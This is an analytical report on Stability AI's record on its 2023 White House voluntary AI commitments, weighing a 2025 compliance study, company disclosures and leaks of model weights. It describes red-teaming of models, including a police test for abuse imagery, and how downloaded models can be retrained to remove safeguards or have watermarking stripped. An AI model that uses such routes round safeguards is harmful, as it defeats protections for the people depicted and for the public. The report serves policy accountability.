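# How Stability AI kept its September 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

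## What Stability AI promised, and what then happened to the company

Stability AI is a London company that develops AI models for generating images, text, sound and video. Emad Mostaque co-founded it in 2019 after working at hedge funds and on cryptocurrency projects. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into pictures. On 12 September 2023, Stability AI and seven other companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) signed eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust at the White House. Seven developers, including OpenAI and Google, had signed a nearly identical text in July, and Apple followed a year later.

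Public evidence shows that Stability AI kept some of these promises. For many others there is no public evidence at all, but this doesn't mean the company broke them, since a breach would need its own evidence.

### The company in September 2023

Unlike most of the other signatories, Stability AI routinely let anyone download its model weights for free, usually under a licence that forbade some uses. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machine. The company also sold access through an API, an online service in which the model stays on the company's computers. It could filter requests and remove abusive users on the API, but it had no such control over downloaded copies.

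Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, made the case for this practice to politicians. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee two months before the signing, Brooks (2023) said the company built open technology to promote transparency, competition and innovation. Later that year, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he reported more than 100 million downloads of the company's models and cited an estimate by the firm Everypixel that Stable Diffusion was behind up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images. He also acknowledged that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse.

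In a post about the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Stability AI said it had signed because it was committed to the "safe development and safe deployment of open models". Brooks told the Senate forum the same thing in almost the same words. Neither he nor the company said what Stability AI would do differently after signing. Brooks did urge the senators to be careful with mandatory disclosure, audits and licensing, which he thought would burden small developers and researchers most. A voluntary pledge was consistent with that position, though he did not make the connection himself.

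### The eight commitments

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text that Stability AI signed, runs to about three pages. In brief, the signatories promised to:

1. Carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, with both staff and outside experts.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
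3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for such reports.
5. Develop ways for people to tell that sound or images are AI-generated. These could be a watermark (a signal hidden in the content itself), provenance metadata (a signed record stored in the file), or both.
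6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy, and work to protect children.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer detection, and support public education about the technology.

Some of these promises are concrete enough to check, such as offering a bug bounty. Much of the rest is vague, and the seventh promise, under which companies "commit generally" to a list of good causes, would be hard for any signatory to break.

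### Which models the promises cover

The text also has a scope clause, which limits commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This limit applies to the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties, marking content and public reporting, and a reader who ignores it will find breaches where there are none. The promises on information sharing, research and society's challenges have no such limit, so they bind the company whatever it releases.

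The July signatories had a different clause. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) measured their models against the industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the examples. A company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without triggering those promises. The September wording measured each company against itself, which was a stricter test for a smaller developer like Stability AI.

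Stability AI's best image model on 12 September 2023 was fairly clearly SDXL. Researchers in Munich released the first Stable Diffusion and the company Runway released version 1.5, but Stability AI took over exclusive development from version 2.0 in late 2022. SDXL was its next major image model, and Brooks dated the SDXL paper to July 2023. *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the company filed in March 2024, listed its "improved image models" as Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and a forthcoming Stable Diffusion 3. The company also had language models, the largest a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with about 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

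If each new model is compared with the company's earlier models of the same kind, the clause works out like this:

| Model | Date | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | July 2023 | No. It is the baseline for images |
| Stable LM 3B (text) | October 2023 | Almost certainly not, being far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model |
| Stable Video Diffusion | November 2023 | Unclear, for want of a comparable earlier video model |
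| Stable LM 2 1.6B (text) | Early 2024 | Almost certainly not, for the same reason as Stable LM 3B |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | Yes |

Comparing each model only with others of its kind is an interpretation, because the September text does not explicitly require it. The text could also be read as using the company's single best model as the baseline for everything. That model might be the large language model, and there is no agreed way to decide whether an image generator is "overall more powerful" than a chatbot. The July clause favours comparing models of the same kind, since its drafters named a separate benchmark for image generation.

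The clause excludes SDXL and the earlier Stable Diffusion models, which stayed in wide use long after the signing. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI counted 2,036 variants of SDXL that outside developers had published by February 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The signed text did not oblige the company to report on SDXL or run a bug bounty for it. Critics may fairly fault the commitments for this, but it is not evidence that Stability AI failed to keep them.

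### Enforcement and duration

The White House text provides for no regulator, deadline, audit or penalty, and it does not ask companies to report on their progress. The sixth promise, which requires reports about new models, comes closest to a disclosure duty, together with a line in the first about publishing red-teaming procedures. A company could fully keep the other promises without ever telling the public. When the first round of commitments came out in July 2023, the campaign group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that the announcement included no way to hold anyone accountable.

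The commitments' loose wording makes the problem worse. A year after the July signing, the newsletter Transformer reviewed the first seven companies' performance in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. He noted that even a bug bounty that excluded many of the flaws in a company's models arguably satisfied the text. The review did not cover Stability AI, but the company had signed much the same language.

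The promises have no fixed end date. Companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. In its September announcement, the White House called them a bridge to government action and mentioned an executive order in preparation. President Biden issued that order, and his successor's administration rescinded it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the rescission did not undo the commitments. The duration clause does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides when they cover enough of the same issues. The European Union's AI Act is binding law on some of these subjects, but it is unclear whether it could release a British company from a promise made to the White House.

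### The upheaval of 2024

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive on 22 March 2024, six months after the signing, and also left the board. He said he wanted to work on the concentration of power in AI. According to Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2022, but by autumn 2023 it was holding early talks about selling itself. Investors were pressing management about the company's finances, and one of the largest, Coatue Management, had sent a letter calling for Mostaque to leave. Senior staff had been leaving for a year. Another co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, had sued over the sale of his stake, alleging that Mostaque and the company had duped him, which they disputed.

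Stability AI was looking for a buyer within weeks or months of signing the commitments, when it was supposed to be putting them into practice.

Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, took over as interim co-chief executives. In April the company laid off about a tenth of its staff. In June Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive, with Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, as executive chairman. A group of investors that included Parker provided new money.

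Responsibility for policy also changed hands, though the date is uncertain. Brooks was still the contact on the March 2024 filing, and a conference page from that year, *Ben Brooks*, listed him as head of public policy. He later became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and his author page at the legal publication Lawfare, also titled *Ben Brooks*, lists the Stability AI post as a former one. By January 2025 Ana Guillen was answering questions about the commitments for the company, but her correspondence gives no job title. It is even less clear who had overall charge of safety, before or after Mostaque left.

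Stability AI still acknowledged its pledge in its March 2024 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, which was gathering views on openly published model weights. The company wrote that "we are signatories to the White House Voluntary AI Commitments". A timestamp in the document's web address points to 28 March, six days after the resignation, although staff may well have drafted the sentence earlier.

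### The Brennan Center's request

Wang and colleagues named eight signatories that had released material or otherwise discussed what they had done about the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They singled out a web page on which Anthropic lists the actions it has taken on each commitment. Stability AI was not among the eight, but neither was any other company from the September group except Salesforce.

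Stability AI's fullest account of its work on the commitments came in response to a request from Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. On 18 December 2024, Ahmed wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a February 2024 accord on AI and elections, listing the progress material his team had already found for each. The entry for Stability AI's White House commitments read "No materials found". He asked for a written statement, organised by numbered commitment if possible.

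Guillen (2025) replied for the company on 21 January 2025, the day after President Biden left office. She had first asked for a short call to give some "off record context". Her statement was organized by the three broad themes of the White House announcement (safe products, security and public trust) rather than by the eight numbered promises, which makes gaps harder to spot. She described red-teaming, security staff, child-safety partnerships and provenance metadata. She did not mention any reward for outsiders who report flaws, any published reports on the company's models, or any work on society's greatest challenges.

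Nobody outside the company seems to have checked her account against the White House promises. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies only on the elections accord and accepted their claims without verifying them. It still singled out Stability AI's reply as an example of vagueness. The company had cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes provenance metadata, without describing anything it had contributed. Later in 2025 Stability AI published an Integrity Transparency Report on its safety work from April 2024 to April 2025.

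Guillen's letter still allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after Mostaque's departure, because it gives dates. In January 2024, with Mostaque still in charge, the company set up a Product Integrity Team to detect and remove abusive users. It tightened its acceptable use policy on 1 March. At some point that month it also hired its first chief information security officer and opened a safety page on its website. After he left, the company introduced a content moderation programme and made a child safety pledge in April, started an internal red-teaming programme in June, partnered with the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that fights child abuse imagery online) in July, and introduced an internal policy on responsible AI development in September.

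The evidence does not show that the new leadership changed how well the company kept its promises, for better or worse. Guillen dated more steps after Mostaque's resignation than before it, which suggests that the turmoil did not halt safety work. But the company chose which steps to list and wanted to make a good impression, and some of the later work came from engineers on the team formed in January, before the resignation. Outside pressure over child safety was also growing in those months, regardless of who was chief executive. The earliest dated step in her letter came about four months after the signing, so there is little from Mostaque's time to compare with the later record.

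### How the 2025 compliance study scored companies

The most systematic assessment of the commitments is the paper by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per promise, each taken from the wording of the text, such as "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes" and "Protect children". They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 decisions.

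The study used only evidence the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. The researchers collected each company's main documents, then ran a standard query for every indicator through an AI search service to find more sources, which they read. Two of the four researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent, and all four discussed the rest until they settled on a score. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, which for Stability AI was Stable Diffusion 3.5. The promises covered that model under the like-with-like reading of the scope clause.

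Stability AI met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 36.7 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent, and the average was 53.3 percent. Stability AI tied with Adobe and Inflection, ahead of only Apple. It also scored below the September group's average of 44.6 percent, so its late signing does not fully explain the result.

The total depends somewhat on how the promises are weighted. Counting indicators gives extra weight to promises that Wang and colleagues split into many parts, such as public reporting, which has seven. If every promise counts equally, Stability AI drops to 30 percent and the all-company average to 49 percent. The scoring also put Stability AI at a disadvantage because companies whose models produce no sound or images automatically received all four points for marking AI-generated content, worth 13 percentage points. Stability AI makes both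 kinds of model, so it had to earn those points.

The biggest limitation is that a zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had met the indicator, not that they found it had failed to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, except under the sixth promise, no signatory had undertaken to publish such evidence, and that a company may have sound reasons for keeping some information private, such as how it guards its model weights. Stability AI's 19 zeros therefore mostly reflect a lack of public evidence. Guillen's letter, which mentioned an internal red-teaming programme, arrived three weeks after the cut-off date and so was not counted.

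The points a company received also need careful interpretation, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A point for Stability AI on the same indicator is evidence of a partnership, but little evidence of how well its models were protected against that kind of abuse.

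## Testing models, publishing the results and hearing from outsiders

Four of the eight promises cover testing models for flaws (red-teaming), publishing reports on models, sharing information, and rewarding outsiders who report problems. Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI seven of the 16 points available for these promises. Some of those points are based on weak evidence, and the company has since published details that might earn it more.

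### Red-teaming

Signatories promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major release of a model in scope. They also promised "significant attention" to a list of risks: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, the effects of connecting a model to other systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The September White House text, unlike the July one, limits this list to risks "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". An image generator can't copy itself or find software vulnerabilities, so the risks that remain for Stable Diffusion are mainly bias and discrimination.

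Stability AI scored one of the three points for this promise. It earned the point, for external red-teaming, by taking part in a public contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who tested language models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Mislove (2023), an official at the White House science office, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that participants tried to make the models produce undesirable output or otherwise fail. The organisers planned to give the data to the developers to help them improve their models.

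The contest is weak evidence that Stability AI kept its promise, because it ran from 10 to 13 August, a month before the company signed, and didn't involve Stable Diffusion. In *Stable Chat, research preview and participation in DEF CON AI Village* (2023), the company said it was entering the open language model it had released on 21 July. It didn't name the model, but this was almost certainly Stable Beluga 2, its large model based on Llama 2. The same announcement launched Stable Chat, a test website for the company's best language models, and The Decoder's *Chat your way to better AI safety with Stable Chat's research preview* identified the model on that site as Stable Beluga.

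The tested model was out of scope because Stability AI had already released it when it signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues still counted the test, even though the model also wasn't the company's flagship. They were equally lenient with Scale AI, which got the same point for the same event although its role was to build the testing platform.

Stability AI had red-teamed its image models before it made the commitments, so the practice did not begin in response to them. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* mentions that the researcher Stella Biderman red-teamed the first release of Stable Diffusion for the company.

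Wang and colleagues withheld the other two points for different reasons. They gave no point for internal red-teaming because the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a short public document on the model's uses, limits and known risks) described red-teaming without separating the work of staff from that of outsiders. They gave none for the range of risks because they found no relevant evidence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned that point, which required testing across every risk on the list. The researchers quoted the list without the September qualification about relevance, so a maker of image generators could have done everything it promised and still scored zero on this point. There is no sign that this happened to Stability AI, which would have had to test at least for bias to keep its promise.

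### The police test and the stand-in for abuse images

Better evidence appeared in 2025, after the study's cut-off. Stability AI's Integrity Transparency Report covers its image, video, 3D and audio models over a year that includes the release of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The company wrote that its Integrity team red-teams models with "both internal and external experts" and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. If the testers find a harmful capability, the company trains the model further to remove it before release.

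Stability AI named one group of outside testers, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team. This British law enforcement unit, which works on child sexual exploitation and abuse, helped red-team Stable Diffusion 3 before its release. The company reported that nobody managed to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

This is much closer to what the company promised than the DEF CON contest was. Independent specialists tested an in-scope model before the public could use it. But the only account is a single sentence from Stability AI. It omits how many prompts the testers used, how long the exercise lasted, and whether the police could alter the model as any later user of the open weights could.

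The company also reported that during the year it had tested all of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM and other child exploitation material, and had found problems in none. But its testers used prompts for adult nudity and adult sexual activity as a stand-in, rather than asking the models for child exploitation material.

Making child abuse images is a crime, so a company can't test a model by having its staff request them. Stability AI doesn't explain why adult nudity is a suitable substitute, but the reasoning is presumably that image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model that can draw both naked adults and children may be able to combine the two, while a model that can't draw nudity at all probably can't make such images.

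If a model produces no nudity in response to many varied prompts, that is fairly reassuring about the unmodified model. A model that produces images of naked adults might or might not be able to produce CSAM, and a nudity test can't determine which. The test can also miss sexualised images of clothed children and abuse that begins with a photograph of a real child.

Stability AI also doesn't specify what it counted as a problem. If it counted any adult nudity, 0 percent would be a strong result, because it would mean that none of its models produced any. The figure means much less if the testers were looking for something closer to child abuse imagery, since their prompts never asked for it.

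The largest gap in the testing concerns open weights. Someone who downloads a model can train it on new pictures, including pornography, and so restore an ability that the company removed. A test of the original model can't rule this out, and outside developers often alter the company's models, as the many variants of SDXL show. The White House text doesn't explicitly require a signatory to test how easily others could undo its safeguards, so omitting such a test isn't a breach, but it does make the 0 percent result less reassuring.

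### Public reports on models

In the sixth promise, companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new model in scope. The reports "should include" the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). Companies also promised to describe what their models could do and which uses were appropriate or inappropriate.

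Wang and colleagues divided this into seven indicators, and Stability AI met four:

| Required content | What the study found | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark results in the Stable Diffusion 3 research paper | Yes |
| Limitations | Some, in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 model card | Yes |
| Appropriate uses | Intended uses in the same model card | Yes |
| Inappropriate uses | A list in the company's acceptable use policy | Yes |
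| Safety evaluations | Nothing relevant | No |
| Effects on societal risks | Nothing relevant | No |
| Results of adversarial testing | Nothing relevant | No |

The 57 percent score was a little below the 64 percent average for all signatories. The researchers had to gather the information for it from several documents, including a paper on the previous version of the model for its capabilities and a policy covering all the company's products for inappropriate uses.

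Stability AI had published what customers need to choose and use a model, but not how it had tested for dangers, what the testers found, or whether the model treats groups of people unfairly. Fairness matters a good deal here because the software draws people on request.

These three zeros count against Stability AI more than most of its others, because here the company promised to publish. Its own model card described red-teaming, so it should have had some results to report, even if the commitment is read as covering only evaluations it had carried out. Brooks had also told the Senate forum in 2023 that the company evaluated and fine-tuned its models to reduce "sexualized or racialized bias". If it was still doing so a year later, it had findings on bias to share as well.

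On the study's evidence, Stability AI kept only part of this promise for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The Integrity Transparency Report partly makes up for this by describing safety testing and giving results. But it appeared months after the model did, and it gives one pair of percentages for all the company's models combined, whereas the commitment calls for a report on each significant release. The results cover only child abuse imagery, and not, for example, how Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicts doctors or criminals.

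Stability AI intends to keep publishing its transparency report, which *Stable Safety*, a page on its website, describes as annual. The White House text doesn't require a yearly report on the whole company, so the report goes beyond the commitment in that respect, though it falls short in another.

### Sharing information

The second promise, to "work toward" sharing information about risks, is looser. Its firmest part is a commitment to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

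Stability AI did join one, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US standards agency) set up. By joining, it kept the one part of the promise that is easy to check. Wang and colleagues gave it and the other 15 signatories a point for this, so the point shows little about how seriously any of them took the promise.

Stability AI earned its second point for commitments it had made about sharing information on CSAM, as part of a child safety pledge organised by the charities Thorn and All Tech Is Human. For this point, the researchers looked for a forum that shares sensitive information about risks and controls what members do with it, and they doubted that the Consortium did this. The six other companies that earned the point belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers.

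The point Stability AI received for sharing information looks like one of the study's more generous decisions in the company's favour. A commitment to share information isn't evidence that the company shared any. The study's criteria call for a forum with restricted membership and rules on how members use what they learn, and neither appears in the brief justification for the point.

The researchers were stricter about direct sharing, and Stability AI received neither of the two points. They wouldn't count its commercial partnerships with other companies, whose main purpose was not safety. They also wouldn't count its appearance at the Senate AI Insight Forum, because the company hadn't initiated the exchange and it wasn't ongoing. In addition, information shared with a government had to go beyond what was already public, and Brooks's statement to the senators is a public document. Only Anthropic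 and OpenAI earned the government point, for signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments.

Excluding the Senate statement is reasonable, because a company can argue for open models, as Brooks mostly did, without revealing anything about dangers it has found. Under the White House text, however, companies agreed to work toward sharing information and to engage closely with governments "as appropriate". The text doesn't require confidential information or a permanent channel. Stability AI's two zeros mean that the researchers found no evidence of the kind of sharing they had in mind, which is a higher standard than the one the company agreed to.

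### Rewards for outsiders who report flaws

The fourth promise is among the most concrete. For systems in scope, companies committed to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for responsibly reporting weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence for either indicator, so Stability AI scored zero out of two.

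Half of the 16 signatories also scored zero. The scoring is slightly harsh because it splits the promise in two, while the text offers the two routes as alternatives. A company that took one route could keep the whole promise and get only half marks, though this did not affect Stability AI's score.

An earlier test gave an even worse impression. In February 2024 Adam Jones, working in a personal capacity, examined how well signatories handled outsiders' reports of ordinary cybersecurity holes and of flaws in the models themselves, such as bias or ways of getting round safeguards. He reviewed each company's reporting process and then submitted test reports to see whether it worked.

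Stability AI scored 1 out of 20, the lowest result. Scale AI was next lowest with 4, while Google and Nvidia got full marks. Jones calculated that a company could have earned 17 points, enough for the top five, just by listing a contact email address and responding to queries. He could find every company's press contact within minutes.

But Jones measured something slightly different from the White House promise. He checked whether an outsider could report a flaw and get a response, not whether the company paid for reports. Scores on the two can differ widely, as they did for Nvidia, which got 20 out of 20 from Jones and zero from Wang and colleagues. Jones also drew his criteria partly from separate British commitments, which included clear reporting procedures. According to his table, Stability AI hadn't made those commitments. And Stable Diffusion 3 wasn't out yet in February 2024, so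 the company may not yet have had a public system covered by the bounty promise. The score is good evidence that Stability AI was hard to reach about flaws, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the White House promise.

The lack of a bounty later that year is more serious, because by then the company had released Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. Wang and colleagues pointed out that companies have a natural incentive to publicise bounties, because publicity attracts more reports. The company's January 2025 letter to the Brennan Center didn't mention one. Stability AI probably did not keep this promise, at least up to that point.

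Stability AI is easier to contact now. Its *Stable Safety* page gives an email address for reporting misuse to its safety team, and a form for users who want to appeal against a warning or suspension. If staff answer messages about model flaws at that address, the company would do far better on Jones's test than it did in 2024. But the page asks for reports of misuse, which usually means something a user has done rather than a weakness a researcher has found in a model. The page also doesn't mention any reward.

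Stability AI wrote in the transparency report that it had received no user reports of CSAM-related violations involving its models. There may have been little to report, but it may also be that few people knew where to send a report, or that those who ran downloaded models had no reason to contact the company.

Weak arrangements for outside reports are common across the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that dealt with flaws specific to AI often excluded the kind that matters most for image generators. Of these policies, 45 percent covered harmful output and 27 percent covered jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

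Among those 264 vendors, an AI company with a general safety address and no stated policy on model flaws is not unusual. But most of the vendors had made no commitments to the White House, and many sell applications built on other companies' models. Piao and colleagues classed 17 percent of the vendors as "proactive" because those companies clarified which AI flaws outsiders could report. The proactive vendors were typically model providers, so they are a fairer comparison for Stability AI, which is also a model provider.

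### Scores that the later disclosures could change

The Integrity Transparency Report would probably earn Stability AI two more points under the study's criteria, both for public reporting. One is for publishing safety evaluations of severe risks, and Wang and colleagues give child safety as an example. The other is for publishing the results of adversarial tests that helped determine whether a model was fit for release. The police test and the company-wide figures seem to meet both requirements, though a strict scorer might object to the lack of detail. The company would earn no point for societal risks, because it still reported nothing about bias.

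The red-teaming score would probably remain one out of three. The police test would support the point for external red-teaming much better than DEF CON did. Stability AI now mentions internal and external testers separately, which addresses one of the researchers' objections on internal red-teaming. But the researchers also required internal tests to cover misuse, societal risks and national security, and the company has described tests only for child abuse imagery.

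The police test might also count as sharing information with a government, since it let a public body examine a model before release. It resembles the agreements that earned Anthropic and OpenAI their points, but the criteria require a sustained arrangement, and Stability AI described work on a single model. Nothing in the report would change the scores for sharing information with other companies or for bug bounties.

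Two more points would raise Stability AI's total from 11 to 13 out of 30, or 43.3 percent. Much of that gain would come from greater openness rather than new work, because the police tested Stable Diffusion 3 before the study's cut-off. Other signatories may also have published more since then, so the higher figure shouldn't be compared with the old averages.

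## Protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content

Stability AI promised to keep model weights secure and to mark AI-generated sound and images. Its practice of publishing model weights complicates both promises. Publishing weights doesn't break the security promise, but it makes the marking promise much harder to keep, because the company can't control what people do with a model on their own computers.

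### What the security promise protects

The third promise covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights". For models in scope, companies agreed to limit access to staff who need the weights for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely enough "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". The promise doesn't forbid Stability AI from publishing a model, because a release the company chooses to make is sanctioned.

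The promise applies in full until the weights are released, which can take months. Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3 on 22 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024). Customers could use the model through the API from 17 April, when SiliconANGLE (2024) reported there was still no date for an open release. Stability AI released the first public weights on 12 June, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases SD3 Medium* (2024). The company therefore had unreleased Stable Diffusion 3 weights to protect for almost 16 weeks, and customers were already using the model for the last eight.

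The promise still covered any weights Stability AI held back after the June release, which included only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a version with 2 billion parameters. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company offered two other versions, Large and Ultra, through its chatbot and on the messaging service Discord. In October the company conceded that Medium "didn't fully meet our standards", as SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) reported, and released Stable Diffusion 3.5 with downloadable weights.

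Model weights that Stability AI plans to give away are still worth protecting, because an early copy can be more dangerous than the published one. The company trains harmful abilities out of its models before release, so someone who stole Stable Diffusion 3 in March might have got a version that still had those abilities.

The founder's departure and staff cuts that spring also raised the risk of insider threats. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available* named another company, Fireworks AI, as its partner in delivering the model, and Fireworks presumably needed a copy of the weights to do so. The announcement promised customers 99.9 percent availability but didn't explain how the partners would protect the weights. Stability AI had hired its first chief information security officer in March, which was a relevant step but reveals little about who could access the weights.

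### Earlier leaks

Unreleased Stability AI models reportedly leaked at least twice before the company made its commitments in September 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records a report that the first Stable Diffusion appeared on the message board 4chan before its release. Users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it.

The second leak involved SDXL 0.9, a test version of SDXL. Stability AI had made the weights available for research and planned an open release in mid-July 2023. Civitai (2023), a site for sharing image models, kept a dated log of the launch. It noted that testers and some community developers had early access and that the model had "leaked to torrent sites". Civitai later crossed out that passage because, by 9 July, Stability AI seemed to have quietly opened the download to everyone. The leak therefore happened by about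 that date, two months before the signing.

Both leaks happened before Stability AI made the commitment, so neither breached it. They do show that the company faced a real risk, and the second shows how giving outsiders early access can undermine a planned release. There seems to be no publicly documented leak of unreleased Stability AI weights since September 2023. This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful thief would keep the theft secret.

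### A score of zero

Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI none of the three points for weight security because they found no evidence on cybersecurity, insider threats or access limits. Ten other signatories scored zero. The average score was 17 percent, the lowest for any of the eight promises, and no company got all three points. Anthropic was the only one to disclose a programme for insider threats.

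Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about their defences, because the details could help an attacker. The researchers accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had met each indicator. Other companies could presumably disclose something without revealing much that is sensitive.

The zero is even less informative about Stability AI than about most of the other companies. The study scored the company on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which anyone could already download, so there was little left to protect. To earn the points, Stability AI would have had to describe publicly how it had protected the model before October, or what precautions it takes for its models in general. Public evidence doesn't establish whether it protected its weights well.

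Wang and colleagues also criticised the White House for giving essentially the same promises to companies with very different businesses. For example, it asked for better security around model weights from companies that mostly don't develop models. Stability AI does develop models, but the broader criticism still applies because the promise was written with secret weights in mind, and a company that intends to publish its weights only has to protect them until release.

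### The argument over open weights

Whether companies should publish weights at all is a separate question, which Stability AI addressed at length in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its March 2024 filing to the NTIA. Much of its case for open models is that outsiders can inspect them, find their flaws and correct them, whereas users of a closed model have to trust its developer. A hospital or bank can also run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier.

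The rest of the case for open weights is largely economic. Stability AI estimated that training a language model with 70 billion parameters from scratch might cost nearly $5 million, which few small developers can afford. With open weights, these developers can start from someone else's model. The company counted 78,493 variants of 18 open model families on Hugging Face, and 1,417 outside developers had published variants of SDXL alone.

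Stability AI also doubted that restrictions would achieve much, arguing that open models tended to catch up with closed ones and were doing so faster. It said they had taken about 28 months to match an early language model but only eight to match a later one. It wanted regulators to consider a ban only after estimating how much danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows and subtracting the effect of other safeguards. It noted that regulators don't license Photoshop even though people use it to fake pictures. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a convincing fake used to take skill and time, and making one with an image generator takes neither.

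Critics of open release object that a developer can't enforce its safeguards once the weights are public. The filing largely concedes this, acknowledging that developers may have "limited visibility or control" over what others do with their models. It answers that several layers of defence work together: safer models, filters in the apps that run them, laws against misuse, and checks by social media platforms.

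The first two layers offer little protection against a determined abuser. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Stability AI knew of this problem, since its filing asked the US AI Safety Institute to study how well models withstand "malicious fine-tuning". The remaining layers are the law, which is usually enforced after the harm is done, and the platforms. According to the filing, the company expects platforms to use watermarks and metadata to spot AI-generated images, but images from downloaded models are the least likely to have them.

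In July 2024, the NTIA took a position close to the company's. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, including with restrictions, if they grew. This finding does not affect whether Stability AI kept its security promise, because the promise allowed open release.

### How watermarks and metadata work

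The fifth promise is meant to help people tell real content from artificial. Signatories agreed to develop "robust" ways of marking sound and images from their publicly available systems in scope, and tools for checking whether a particular item came from one of those systems. The mark should identify the service or model but needn't identify the user. The promise doesn't cover content that people can readily distinguish from reality, such as an obvious cartoon.

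An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. People can't see it, but decoding software can read a short message from it. In the code for SDXL, the message is the same 48 bits in every picture, so it can indicate which software made an image but not who made it.

Watermarks can survive some editing, as Meta explained when it introduced its own method in 2023, but heavy compression, cropping or a pass through another AI model may still destroy them. Open models have a more basic weakness, because many methods add the watermark in a separate step after the model makes the picture, and anyone who runs the code can delete that step.

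C2PA, the industry standard for provenance metadata, attaches a record to the file without changing the pixels. Stability AI's record contains the model's name and version, and the company seals it with a cryptographic certificate. If someone alters the record, the seal no longer matches, so a false record is hard to pass off as genuine.

The seal doesn't stop anyone from removing the record. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and some websites and editing programs routinely strip metadata. An image without a record could be a photograph or an AI-generated picture that has lost its record.

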